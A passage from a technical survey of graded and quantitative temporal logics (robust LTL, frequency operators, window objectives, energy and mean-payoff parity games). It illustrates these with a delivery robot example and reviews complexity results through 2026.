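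Tabuada and Neider write formulas of *robust LTL* like LTL formulas, with a dot added to each temporal operator. Basic propositions have the value 1111 or 0000. "And" takes the minimum of two values and "or" takes the maximum. The first digit of G φ is 1 if the first digit of φ is always 1, the second if φ's second digit is 1 from some step on, the third if φ's third digit is 1 infinitely often, and the fourth if φ's fourth digit is 1 at least once. Each digit of F φ is 1 if the same digit of φ is 1 at some step.

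Negation turns 1111 into 0000 and every other value into 1111, because only 1111 counts as true and the other four values are degrees of falsehood. Negating 0111 twice therefore gives 0000 rather than 0111, so robust LTL is not based on a De Morgan lattice.

### Small faults in the assumption

Implication follows the Gödel rule, so a → b has the value 1111 if a ≤ b and the value b otherwise. Suppose the manager assumes that the mail room door is always clear and requires the robot to always be on schedule. The specification is then G clear → G onschedule.

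| Trace | Value of G clear | Value of G onschedule | LTL verdict | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone blocks the door once; the robot falls behind for ten steps and then recovers for good | 0111 | 0111 | True | 1111 |
| Someone blocks the door once; the robot stays behind schedule for ever after | 0111 | 0001 | True | 0001 |
| Someone blocks the door every night; the robot falls behind every night and catches up every morning | 0011 | 0011 | True | 1111 |

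LTL accepts all three traces because the assumption is false on each. Robust LTL rejects the second, where a brief obstruction leads to a permanent failure. A value below 1111 still shows which weaker guarantee the robot kept, in this case that it was on schedule at least once.

The method does not help when the assumption has only two grades. A basic "eventually p" is either 1111 or 0000, since it can fail in only one way. In the vacuum cleaner example from the first section, if the assumption that the cat will at some point be out of each room were false, its value would be 0000 and the implication would still have the value 1111. Tabuada and Neider sketch a dual logic that grades the ways of *satisfying* "eventually", but they leave open how to grade both satisfaction and violation in one logic.

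The grades of G(request → F answer) are also surprising. If requests arrive every ten steps and the robot never answers, the formula has the value 0011, because the part inside G is true at the nine steps out of ten without a request. The value falls to 0000 only if a request arrives at every step. Tabuada and Neider see the intermediate values as a strength because they match established notions of fairness. For example, 0111 means that infinitely many requests lead to infinitely many answers. For the manager, however, the grade of a robot that ignores everyone depends on how often people call it.

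### Cost, extensions and combinations

Robust LTL expresses the same properties as LTL. The first digit of a formula's value is its ordinary LTL verdict, and four LTL formulas can describe the four digits. These formulas can be exponentially longer than the original, so Tabuada and Neider build an automaton directly, much as Almagor and colleagues did for LTL[F]. For a formula with k distinct subformulas, the automaton's size grows roughly as 5ᵏ, compared with 2ᵏ for LTL. Synthesis still takes doubly exponential time.

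*Being correct is not enough* (Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues, 2021) reduces the 5ᵏ bound to at most 3ᵏ for a large fragment of robust LTL, which restricts only what may appear on the left of nested implications. For ten subformulas, the bound is about 1,000 for LTL, 59,000 for this fragment and 9.8 million for full robust LTL. In the paper's experiments, model checking took only slightly more computation than for LTL and scaled similarly with formula length.

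Nayak, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Computation Tree Logic*, extend the five values to CTL and to CTL\*, which contains both CTL and LTL. In their example, office workers should never visit a robot's dock, and the robot should always be *able* to return to the dock in one step. LTL cannot express this guarantee because it concerns a possible move, not an actual one. If the workers visit the dock a few times and then stop, the robot must eventually regain this ability for good. The robust versions have the same complexity as the originals:

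| Logics | Model checking | Does any model satisfy the formula? | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL, robust CTL | Polynomial time | Exponential time | Exponential time |
| LTL, robust LTL | Polynomial memory | Polynomial memory | Doubly exponential time |
| CTL\*, robust CTL\* | Polynomial memory | Doubly exponential time | Doubly exponential time |

Robust CTL can express more than CTL. For example, requiring "on every run, always p" to have a value of at least 0111 means that on every run, p always holds from some point on. No CTL formula can express this. Nayak and colleagues also list robust versions of probabilistic logics and of alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what groups of agents can enforce.

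Synthesis for robust LTL originally assumed a hostile environment. If such an environment can prevent the robot from achieving more than 0011, a strategy that guarantees 0011 counts as optimal, even if it misses a chance to achieve 0111 after the environment makes a mistake. Anevlavis and colleagues describe later work on adaptive strategies, which exploit such mistakes and are no more complex than ordinary ones.

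Besides lacking robustness, LTL cannot express "a request arrives at every even-numbered step". Linear dynamic logic can, because it includes regular expressions. LTL also cannot require that the waits for an answer have some upper bound, but Prompt-LTL can. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann show in *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) that one can combine any two of robustness, regular expressions and bounded waits without raising the complexity above that of LTL.

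### Grades from the logic and grades from the designer

In most graded logics the designer supplies numbers, through functions in LTL[F], an avoiding function in fuzzy-time logic, or values for the propositions. For example, *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) uses graded propositions for the heights at which security drones fly. Anevlavis and colleagues object that designers often cannot tell which numbers will produce the behaviour they want. Robust LTL avoids this problem and applies to any existing LTL specification unchanged.

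The wording of the formula still affects the grades. G ¬corridor and ¬F corridor are equivalent in LTL, but in robust LTL the first has five possible values and the second has only two, because F corridor is either 1111 or 0000. Someone who rewrites a specification into an equivalent LTL formula may therefore remove its grades without noticing.

A designer can also use this effect deliberately. Since double negation turns every value except 1111 into 0000, the manager can write

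¬¬G ¬corridor ∧ G onschedule.

This formula has the value 0000 if the robot ever enters the corridor, and otherwise its value depends on how punctual the robot is. Without the double negation, one trip through the corridor would count the same as one late delivery.

A monitor can learn little from these grades while the robot is running. Once it has seen one step that satisfies p and one that does not, it can rule out 1111 and 0000 for G p, but no finite observation can rule out any of the other three values. In finite episodes, FG p and GF p depend only on the last step, so a robot that is behind schedule all day and catches up at the final step gets 0111, the same as a robot that was behind for a single step in the morning.

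On infinite runs, robust LTL separates runs with no violations from those with finitely many and those with infinitely many, but it does not count violations. A robot that is late twice and a robot that is late two thousand times both get the truth value 0111 if they are punctual from then on. If the specification requires punctuality only on the assumption that doors stay open, a door that is blocked once can therefore excuse two thousand late deliveries. Anevlavis and colleagues point out that the logic also does not distinguish between breaking one assumption and breaking several.

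If requests arrive every ten steps, the deadline formula from the first section gives the value 0011 both to a robot that misses the deadline on every hundredth request and to one that misses it on every request. It also ranks a robot that is late a million times and then always on time above one that is late once a year forever.

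## Tolerating occasional violations: frequency operators

Robust LTL gives the same grade to a robot that misses every hundredth deadline and a robot that misses every second one, because both meet infinitely many deadlines and miss infinitely many. Frequency operators distinguish the two by letting a formula require that something holds, say, 99% of the time, though the verdict is again either true or false.

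### Frequency until and long-run "always"

Bollig, Decker and Leucker (2012), in *Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic*, relax the until operator. The formula φ U^{≥c} ψ holds at step i if there is a step j ≥ i such that

- ψ holds at step j, and
- φ holds on at least c · (j − i) of the steps from i up to, but not including, j.

With c = 1 this is the ordinary until. The other common operator is a long-run form of "always". G^{≥p} φ holds if

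lim inf_{n→∞} (1/n) · (number of steps i < n at which φ holds) ≥ p.

A variant uses lim sup, the upper limit average, instead.

Suppose the delivery robot should keep its tray level until it answers a request, and its trajectory begins like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *level* | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *answer* | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
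| Share of earlier steps with *level* | – | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 |

The formula *level* U *answer* is false, because the tray tilts at step 1, before either answer. But *level* U^{≥3/4} *answer* is true because of the answer at step 5. The earlier answer is not enough, because the tray had been level for only half the time by then. A smooth second delivery can therefore make up for a bad first one, which the manager may not have intended. Bollig and colleagues also discuss a variant that measures the frequency only up to the first step where ψ holds.

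If these six steps repeat forever, the tray is level on 5/6 of all steps, so G^{≥0.8} *level* is true and G^{≥0.99} *level* is false.

The percentage is a share of steps, which can be misleading when a requirement concerns requests. Let *ok* abbreviate "if a request arrives now, an answer comes within three steps", and suppose a request arrives every ten steps. Then *ok* is true at the nine steps out of ten without a request, so a robot that is late on every tenth request still satisfies G^{≥0.99} *ok*. To require on-time answers to 99% of requests, the manager has to write G^{≥0.999} *ok*, and this bound is right only while requests keep arriving at the same rate. *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (2011) avoids the problem with a conditional frequency, which counts only the steps where a chosen condition holds, such as *request*.

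### Why counting over prefixes is undecidable

Satisfiability is the question of whether any word satisfies a given formula. No algorithm can answer it for LTL with frequency until, because two requirements of "at least half" can force two counts to be equal. Take a word with k copies of *a*, then m copies of *b*, then *c* for ever, and the formula

(a U^{≥1/2} G c) ∧ (b U^{≥1/2} G c).

Each until has to end in the final stretch of *c*'s, after all the *a*'s and *b*'s. The condition on *a* gives k ≥ m and the condition on *b* gives m ≥ k, so k = m. A formula can use such equality tests to describe the run of a two-counter machine, as it could with averages of discounted values.

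A frequency until need not end at the next block of letters, so a formula cannot simply compare neighbouring blocks. *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* (2020) corrects an error in Bollig and colleagues' first proof. The corrected formulas count from each block to a marker near the end of the machine's run. If two kinds of letter balance from one block to the marker, and also from the next block to the marker, they must balance between the two blocks.

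Much weaker logics are also undecidable. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn (2020), in *"Most of" leads to undecidability*, keep only "eventually" and an operator for "at least half of the steps so far satisfied φ". Satisfiability and model checking for this logic are undecidable even on finite words. Restricting negation makes satisfiability decidable again. Bollig and colleagues similarly forbid negating a frequency until or nesting one on the left of another. An algorithm can then reduce satisfiability to systems of linear inequalities over whole numbers.

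One can restrict the model instead of the formula. *Model-checking Counting Temporal Logics on Flat Structures* (Decker, Habermehl and colleagues, 2017) shows that model checking is decidable for several counting logics if each state of the model lies on at most one simple loop. Few buildings meet this restriction, because a junction where the robot can go round either of two loops violates it.

### Long-run frequencies in MDPs

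G^{≥p} φ avoids the problem because it is true either at every step of a run or at none, like the earlier assertions about long-run averages. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt and Krčál, 2015) studies LTL extended with this operator. For Markov chains, computing the probability that a formula of the extended logic holds is no harder than for ordinary LTL.

In an MDP, where the robot also makes choices, they can compute the best probability only when every frequency bound is 1. Even then, the robot may need infinite memory. Suppose it must visit the basement infinitely often, but the long-run fraction of time it spends upstairs must be 1. It can do both by visiting the basement less and less often. With finite memory, it would either stop visiting eventually or spend a positive fraction of its time there in the long run.

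Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský (2015), in *Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU*, allow any frequency bound, but only in a fragment of the logic. Until may not occur inside G or G^{≥p}, though "eventually" and "next" may. The formula G^{≥0.999} *ok* belongs to the fragment. Their method has three steps:

1. Translate the formula into a deterministic automaton. For G^{≥0.999} *ok*, the automaton starts a token at every step, which tracks whether *ok* holds at that step. Each token succeeds or fails within three steps. The automaton stores how many tokens are at each stage and emits the number that have just succeeded. The long-run average of the emitted numbers is the share of steps at which *ok* holds.
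2. Run the automaton alongside the MDP.
3. Find the parts of the combined MDP in which the robot can stay for ever and get from any state to any other. In each part, the best probability of satisfying the acceptance condition is either 0 or 1, and a polynomial-time algorithm determines which. The robot then maximises its probability of reaching a part where it is 1.

The acceptance condition combines long-run averages with requirements that some states be visited infinitely often and others only finitely often. Constructing the strategy takes doubly exponential time.

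A token tracking an "eventually" formula F ψ inside the frequency operator could stay unresolved for ever. To avoid this, the automaton can replace F ψ with an assumption about whether ψ recurs for ever, and check that assumption separately. If ψ does recur, F ψ holds at every step. Otherwise it holds at only finitely many steps, which do not affect a long-run share. This replacement does not work for "until", which can hold on, for example, a third of all steps.

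Nested frequency operators can be removed, but the formula may grow exponentially. G^{≥p} φ has the same truth value at every step, so one can write the surrounding formula once with "true" in its place and once with "false", and join the two cases with "or". Ten nested operators can produce 2¹⁰ cases.

Nested frequency operators also express less than they appear to. The formula G^{≥0.9} G^{≥0.99} *ok* means the same as G^{≥0.99} *ok*, because the inner formula is true either on all days or on none. A manager therefore can't use it to say that on nine days out of ten, the robot is punctual 99% of the time.

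Later work has often kept the frequencies outside the LTL formula. *MULTIGAIN 2.0* (Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that finds MDP strategies that satisfy an LTL formula together with bounds on long-run averages and on the share of time spent in given states. *Control Synthesis against LTL Specifications with Long-Run Visit Proportion Objectives* (2026) also combines an LTL formula with long-run shares.

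### Three meanings of "99% of the time"

"Service is good 99% of the time" can refer to a share of the steps on each run, a probability over runs, or a share within every stretch of, say, 100 steps. Each of the following systems satisfies a different combination:

| System | Long-run share of at least 99%, with probability 1 | Probability of at least 99% that service never fails | At least 99 good steps in every 100 in a row |
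|---|---|---|---|
| One robot in 100 is broken from the start; the others never fail | No | Yes | No |
| Service fails at exactly every hundredth step | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outages get longer and longer, but also much rarer | Yes | No | No |

No system can satisfy only the last column, because 99 good steps in every 100 also give a long-run share of 99%.

Averaging over a fleet hides the difference between the first two systems, since the expected share of good steps is 99% in both. A specification should therefore state separately how many runs must be good and how good each run must be. In an example from Forejt and colleagues, a server in the worker role must process requests within two steps. This condition must hold on at least 85% of the steps in a run, and the probability that a run meets this threshold must be at least 0.95.

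### Outages that grow without bound

The last system in the table can be made precise. Let outage number k start at step k³ and last k steps. The gap between the starts of outages k and k + 1 is 3k² + 3k + 1, so outages never overlap. By the end of outage k, k³ + k steps have passed, and

1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2

of them were bad. The share of bad steps is therefore (k + 1)/(2(k² + 1)), which tends to 0.

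| Outage | Starts at step | Length | Share of bad steps by its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 5.4% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.050% |

Between outages, the share of time spent in outages only falls, so the long-run frequency of good service is 1. Even G^{≥1} *good* is true, although for any given length, infinitely many outages last longer.

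If the requirement is only 99%, outages can cause trouble even if they never get longer. A robot that is out of service for three and a half days in a row every year still meets the requirement.

### Window objectives

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013), in *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows*, require the average to recover within a limited time. Give each good step weight 1 and each bad step weight 0, and choose a threshold of 0.99 and a maximum length ℓ_max. The *direct fixed window* objective requires that from every step i, for some ℓ ≤ ℓ_max,

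(wᵢ + wᵢ₊₁ + … + wᵢ₊ℓ₋₁)/ℓ ≥ 0.99.

The window that starts at step i *closes* when the average first reaches the threshold. If an objective's name lacks the word "direct", the requirement applies only from some step onwards. The *bounded window* objective requires only that some value of ℓ_max works for the run.

The average takes at least 99k good steps to recover from an outage of k steps, so the window takes at least 100k steps to close. With ℓ_max = 1,000, no outage may last longer than ten steps. The run with growing outages violates this limit from outage 11 on. It also fails the bounded version, because its outages eventually become too long for any given limit.

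The window length is a maximum so that raising it never makes the requirement stricter. With a fixed length, a longer window could be stricter. For example, if good and bad steps alternate and the threshold is 1/2, every stretch of exactly two steps passes, but some stretches of exactly three steps fail.

A monitor can detect a violation of the direct fixed version within ℓ_max steps, whereas no finite observation can refute a long-run share. If the total length is known in advance, a monitor can also refute an overall frequency early. In *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Series of Events* (2026), for example, four coin tosses must include two heads and two tails. If the first three tosses are all tails, the requirement is already violated before the fourth.

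To find a strategy in a game, Chatterjee and colleagues subtract the threshold from every weight, so that a window closes when its total reaches 0. They then compute the best total the robot can guarantee after 1, 2, …, ℓ_max steps, taking the maximum at the robot's vertices and the minimum at the opponent's. The robot needs to track only the oldest open window, because that window's total stays below 0 until it closes, which means every window opened in the meantime has also closed by then.

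The computational price depends on whether the robot has one set of weights or several, such as separate ones for punctuality and battery level.

| Objective | One set of weights | Several sets of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | In NP and coNP | coNP-complete |
| Fixed window | Polynomial time in the size of the game and ℓ_max | Complete for exponential time |
| Bounded window | In NP and coNP | No primitive recursive algorithm; possibly undecidable |

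In 2013, the fixed-window problem could be solved in polynomial time, while the known algorithms for the long-run average were much slower. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists quasi-polynomial algorithms for long-run averages, produced by an internal OpenAI model, that narrow this gap.

Windows also require more memory. With one set of weights, a robot that can guarantee a long-run average needs to know only its current position to do so. For a fixed window, it may also have to remember how many steps remain before the window must close.

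With one set of weights, a robot that can guarantee an average strictly above the threshold can also guarantee some bound on the length of the windows, though the bound may be too large to be useful. For a game with S states and whole-number weights of size at most W, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that (S − 1)(S·W + 1) steps are enough. With 50 states and a threshold of 0.99, the rescaled weights are 1 and −99, and the formula gives 242,599 steps.

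*Life is Random, Time is Not* (Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues, 2019) extends window objectives to MDPs, where random faults cause a further difficulty. Suppose service fails independently at each step with probability 0.001, whatever the robot does. With probability 1, the long-run share of good steps on an endless run is 99.9%, but outages of every length also occur infinitely often, so the run violates the window objective for every ℓ_max. The manager could instead require a high probability that the windows close during a single shift.

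## Energy, mean payoff and a Boolean requirement in one game

A window objective permits a bad stretch as long as the average recovers soon enough. A battery sets a stricter limit, because a robot that runs out of charge stops, and no later surplus can help. Energy games model such limits. Chakrabarti, de Alfaro and colleagues introduced them in *Resource Interfaces* (2003), where software components share a limited resource.

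### The least credit

An energy game is a two-player game on a graph whose edges carry whole-number weights, positive for gains and negative for costs. The robot starts with a credit c₀ ≥ 0 and wins a play with weights w₀, w₁, w₂, … if

c₀ + w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ ≥ 0 for every n.

Suppose the delivery robot moves between a dock, a hall and a mail room, and a visitor in the hall decides whether to block it.

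| Position | Who chooses | Move | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Robot | Charge, then drive to the hall | +6 |
| Hall | Visitor | Let the robot through to the mail room | −1 |
| Hall | Visitor | Block the way, so that the robot takes a detour to the mail room | −4 |
| Mail room | Robot | Return to the dock | −2 |
| Mail room | Robot | Go back to the hall for another delivery | −1 |

To take an edge of weight w to a position that needs credit c, the robot needs max(0, c − w). At its own positions it can pick the edge with the smallest such number, while at the visitor's positions it has to be ready for the largest. Starting from 0 everywhere and applying this rule repeatedly gives the least credit for each position:

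| Round | Dock | Hall | Mail room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

A robot in the hall with 6 units of energy can survive a detour and still reach the dock. With 5 units, it would have 1 left in the mail room, just enough to return to the hall with none left.

If the detour used 5 units of energy instead of 4, a full round trip could lose 1 unit, and the estimates would rise forever. The algorithm can detect this because the credit needed to win is bounded. If the robot can win at all, it can win with a strategy that depends only on its position, and under such a strategy no reachable cycle loses energy. The lowest charge therefore occurs on a path that never repeats a position. With n positions and weights of size at most W, that path uses at most (n − 1)W units, which is 12 here, so an estimate above 12 means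 no credit is enough.

The running time is polynomial in n and W. Such an algorithm is called *pseudopolynomial*, because W can be exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write it.

Patricia Bouyer and colleagues added upper bounds in *Infinite Runs in Weighted Timed Automata with Energy Constraints* (2008). Under a weak upper bound, any charge above the battery's capacity is lost, and a capacity of 6 is enough for the robot. Under a strict upper bound, exceeding the capacity counts as a failure, as with a tank that must not overflow.

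With a strict bound of 6, the visitor can step aside and defeat a robot that starts at the dock. The robot then reaches the mail room with 5 units. If it returns to the dock, it arrives with 3, and the next charge takes it to 9, above the bound. If it goes back to the hall, it arrives with 4, and a detour leaves it empty in the mail room. Because the right move can depend on the exact charge, deciding who wins under a strict bound is complete for exponential time.

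### Credits and averages

A mean-payoff game uses the same kind of graph, but the robot maximises the long-run average weight. In 1979, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position.

Some finite credit is enough in the energy game exactly when the robot can guarantee an average of at least 0 in the mean-payoff game:

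- If a credit c₀ is enough, the total after n steps is never below −c₀. The average is then at least −c₀/n, which tends to 0.
- If the robot can guarantee an average of at least 0, it can do so with a strategy that depends only on its position. No reachable cycle has a negative total, since the opponent could repeat it forever. The running total therefore never falls below −(n − 1)W, and a credit of (n − 1)W is enough.

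The same method works for any threshold a/b after replacing each weight w with bw − a. For the threshold 1/3, the weights of the robot's worst round trip become 17, −13 and −7. They add up to −3, so the robot cannot guarantee an average of 1/3. It can guarantee 0, because the original weights of that trip add up to 0.

A strategy that depends only on position is also a short certificate for the answer "yes". Once it is fixed, only the opponent has choices left, and a standard algorithm can check for a negative cycle in polynomial time. The opponent's strategies certify the answer "no" in the same way, so the threshold problem is in both NP and coNP.

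### Several resources

With several resources, each edge has one weight per resource, and no total may fall below 0. Suppose the robot moves a ream of paper between two printers at each step. One move has weights (−1, +1) and the other (+1, −1). Repeating either move eventually empties a printer, but alternating can continue forever. The robot needs one bit of memory to alternate, although it never changes position. There is also no single least credit, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both enough and (0, 0) is not.

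Deciding whether some amount of credit is enough becomes coNP-complete, as does the corresponding problem for several long-run averages. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) shows that the problem for averages is NP-complete if the robot may base its choices only on its current position.

### An average subject to "infinitely often"

Neither a limit average nor an energy condition alone can express "the robot answers infinitely often". Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński therefore added a parity condition to the limit average in *Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2005). A play that satisfies the parity condition is worth its limit average, and any other play is worth −∞, so the robot must maximise the average without violating the Boolean requirement.

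An agent may be able to meet each requirement separately but not all of them together. In Najib's smallest example, an agent chooses once between two states that it can never leave. A safety property holds forever in the first state, where the mean payoff is 0, but fails in the second, where the mean payoff is 1, so no strategy achieves both the property and a mean payoff of 1.

Even when the two requirements are compatible, optimising the average can produce odd strategies. Suppose each round of the robot's work takes one step and has payoff 1, while a trip from the workplace to the service station and back takes two steps and has payoff 0. The robot must visit the station infinitely often. If it makes a trip after every k rounds of work, its average payoff per step is k/(k + 2).

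| Rounds of work between trips | Average | Memory states needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 98 | 0.98 | 99 |
| 198 | 0.99 | 199 |
| 1,998 | 0.999 | 1,999 |

As in the earlier example of the basement visits, no finite-memory strategy achieves an average of 1. A robot with M memory states that works M rounds in a row has been at the workplace M + 1 times, so some memory state has occurred there twice, and the robot repeats the same choices and never leaves. To keep visiting the station, it can work at most M − 1 rounds between trips, so its average is at most (M − 1)/(M + 1).

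With infinite memory, the robot can work one round before the first trip, two before the second, and so on. After m trips its average is

(m(m + 1)/2) / (m(m + 1)/2 + 2m) = (m + 1)/(m + 5).

This is 0.73 after 10 trips and 0.96 after 95, and tends to 1. The robot still visits the station infinitely often, so it achieves the best possible value.

Najib proves that finite memory is enough for any threshold strictly below the best value. The memory needed can grow in proportion to the threshold's denominator, as it does in this game, where a threshold of 99/100 takes 199 states and 999/1,000 takes 1,999.

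Meeting targets for several averages at once can require infinite memory, even without a Boolean requirement. Suppose the robot receives rewards of (2, 0) per step at one site and (0, 2) at another, and each move between them takes one step with no reward. If it stays k steps at each site, both averages are k/(k + 1). Both can reach 1 only if the stays grow longer without bound, which requires infinite memory.

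### What "infinitely often" leaves open

Someone who asks for infinitely many service visits probably means regular ones. Optimal strategies differ in how far they depart from that. If each step takes a minute, the schedule that adds one round each time has gaps of about 17 hours after a year and about a week after a century. A schedule that doubles the number of rounds each time has the same value, an average of 1, but its twentieth gap lasts a year. The objective would also allow the robot to skip all service for its first ten years.

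The vague wording does little harm when the robot has no average to maximise. If "infinitely often" is the only requirement, the robot is playing a parity game and needs no memory beyond the automaton's state. It can therefore keep the gaps between visits shorter than the number of positions in the combined graph, because a longer gap would contain a cycle without a visit, which the opponent could repeat forever. Maximising the average removes this accidental limit, since each visit lowers the accumulated payoff and postponing it carries no penalty.

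A user who wants a finite controller must accept an average slightly below 1. The accepted error, which the user may think of as numerical precision, then determines the maintenance schedule. An error of 0.01 allows 198 rounds between visits, a little over three hours, while an error of 0.001 allows 1,998 rounds, about 33 hours.

Writing the interval into the specification would be safer. With a limit of 500 rounds between visits, the best average is 500/502, or about 0.996, and a finite-memory strategy can achieve it. "Infinitely often" remains useful if nobody yet knows the right interval and the designer only wants to rule out strategies that stop visiting altogether.

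### Energy with a parity condition

In *Energy Parity Games*, first published in 2010, Chatterjee and Doyen combined the parity condition with a battery constraint instead of an average. The robot wins if, from some finite initial credit, it can satisfy the parity condition without its running total ever falling below 0. Whenever the robot can win, it can do so with finite memory.

Subtracting 1 from every weight turns the service example with threshold 1 into an energy parity game. Work then has weight 0, and each of a trip's two steps has weight −1. Every visit permanently lowers the energy by 2, so infinitely many visits exhaust any initial credit and the robot loses. It can still achieve an average of 1 in the mean-payoff parity game. Najib shows that the robot wins the energy parity game exactly when a finite-memory strategy satisfies the parity condition with an average of at least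 0, so the two games differ only because of infinite memory.

Chatterjee and Doyen's reduction gets around this difference by adding a small amount to every weight. With n positions and whole-number weights, 1/(n + 1) is enough. If the robot cannot reach an average of 0, the opponent can force it into cycles that average at most −1/n, which stay negative after the addition. If the robot can reach 0, it can get as close to 0 as needed with finite memory, and the addition then makes the average positive.

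The service example has two positions, so each weight rises by 1/3. Multiplying by 3 to remove the fractions gives work a weight of +1 and each step of a trip a weight of −2. Four rounds of work now offset one trip, so the robot wins with five memory states. The algorithm correctly reports that an average of 1 is achievable. However, a controller that makes a trip after every four rounds averages only 4/6, or about 0.67, so a strategy taken directly from the energy game may not achieve an average of 1.

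### Solving the combined game

For a requirement such as "visit the station infinitely often", the following procedure decides from which positions the robot can also guarantee an average of at least 0:

1. Find the positions from which the robot cannot force a visit to the station. Remove them, together with every position from which the opponent can force the play into them.
2. Solve the mean-payoff game on what is left. Remove the positions with a value below 0, again with every position from which the opponent can force the play there.
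3. Repeat both steps until nothing more disappears.

From every remaining position, the robot can both force a visit and guarantee an average of at least 0. It alternates between following its mean-payoff strategy and forcing a visit, with ever longer periods between visits so that they don't affect the long-run average.

The 2005 algorithm extends this idea to any number of priorities, the numbers that define a parity condition. It handles the highest priority, calls itself on smaller games with fewer priorities, and solves mean-payoff games as subproblems. The number of priorities appears in the exponent of its running time.

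Daviaud, Jurdziński and Lazić reduced this dependence in *A Pseudo-Quasi-Polynomial Algorithm for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2018). A running time is *quasi-polynomial* if its exponent grows only like a power of log n, as in n^{log n}. With base-2 logarithms and n = 1,024, n^{log n} is 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴. Their algorithm builds on a 2017 quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games. It is called "pseudo-quasi-polynomial" because its running time still grows with the size of the weights rather than the number of their digits.

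### The results of autumn 2026

For plain mean-payoff games, the best algorithms before autumn 2026 were either pseudopolynomial or randomised and subexponential. The *OpenAI Math Collection*, a set of 722 mathematical manuscripts released on 6 October 2026 (Fortnow, *Open No More*, 7 October 2026), includes quasi-polynomial algorithms for these games. The algorithms also cover games with chance and mean-payoff parity games.

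*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) solves many of the same games in quasi-polynomial time by a different method. In a discounted game, one can improve a guess at the values by recomputing each position's value from those of its successors. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the gap between the discount factor and 1. But discounted games that encode long-run questions need a very small γ. If γ is 2⁻⁵⁰, simple repetition may take around 10¹⁵ rounds.

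Their algorithm instead keeps a cube that contains the correct values, with one dimension per position. In each round it moves one face inwards in every dimension, which shortens the sides by an eighth. To choose faces that it can move safely, it solves smaller problems with half the dimensions and combines many weak answers by majority vote. For d dimensions and error ε, the running time is at most

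(log(1/(γε)))^{C log² d}

for a fixed constant C. The OpenAI algorithms rely on the fact that raising one position's value never lowers another's, while this algorithm works without that assumption.

Policy iteration, an older method, starts with some strategy and keeps switching to better moves until none is left. It does well in practice even though its worst case is exponential, and another result from October helps explain why. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) proves that a variant takes polynomial time on average when small random noise is added to the weights. The result covers games without chance. For MDPs, earlier work rules out such a guarantee for policy iteration.

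On 28 November, Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information. In these games the players take turns and see everything that has happened, and chance may decide some moves. Papers from October and early November still listed whether mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time as a major open problem.

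Older reductions extend the result to other games. *Simple stochastic games* are turn-based games with chance in which one player tries to reach a target. According to *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025), Andersson and Miltersen proved that finding optimal strategies in perfect-information zero-sum games is polynomial-time equivalent to finding them in simple stochastic games. Soleymani and Farina describe further reductions that connect these games to deterministic mean-payoff, energy and parity games.

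| Problem | Complexity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-payoff game | Polynomial time | It is a perfect-information stochastic game in which chance never moves |
| Energy game with one resource: is some credit enough? | Polynomial time | Equivalent to a mean-payoff game with threshold 0 |
| Parity game | Polynomial time | Reduces to a mean-payoff game |
| Mean-payoff parity game, fixed number of priorities | Polynomial time | The 2005 algorithm then solves only polynomially many mean-payoff games |
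| Mean-payoff parity and energy parity games, any number of priorities | Quasi-polynomial time | OpenAI's algorithm, and the equivalence between the two games |
| Energy game with several resources: is some credit enough? | coNP-complete | The November result does not apply |

The reduction from parity games shows why pseudopolynomial algorithms were not enough. It replaces priority p with the weight (−n)ᵖ, so for n = 3 the priorities 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 1, −3, 9 and −27. On a cycle of at most n edges, the highest priority outweighs the others combined, so the total is positive exactly when that priority is even. These weights are so large that a pseudopolynomial algorithm, whose running time depends on their size, takes exponential time. But they need only about p log n digits, so an algorithm whose running time depends on the number of digits can handle them.

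Mean-payoff parity games are not on the list of equivalent problems, so the November result does not by itself give a polynomial-time algorithm for solving them with an arbitrary number of priorities. It also does not make LTL synthesis easy, because the automaton for an LTL formula can have doubly exponentially many states, and a fast game algorithm still has to process all of them.

### Values without strategies

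A manager who knows that the robot can guarantee an average of 0.8 still needs a controller that does so. In a discounted game, one can compute the optimal moves from the values of all the positions in linear time, but in a mean-payoff game the values may not help at all. Suppose position A has a loop with weight −1 and an edge to position B, which has only a loop with weight 0. Both positions have value 0, since the robot can go from A to B. The loop at A and the edge to B therefore both lead to a position with value 0, so the values do not show that the robot should avoid the loop at A.

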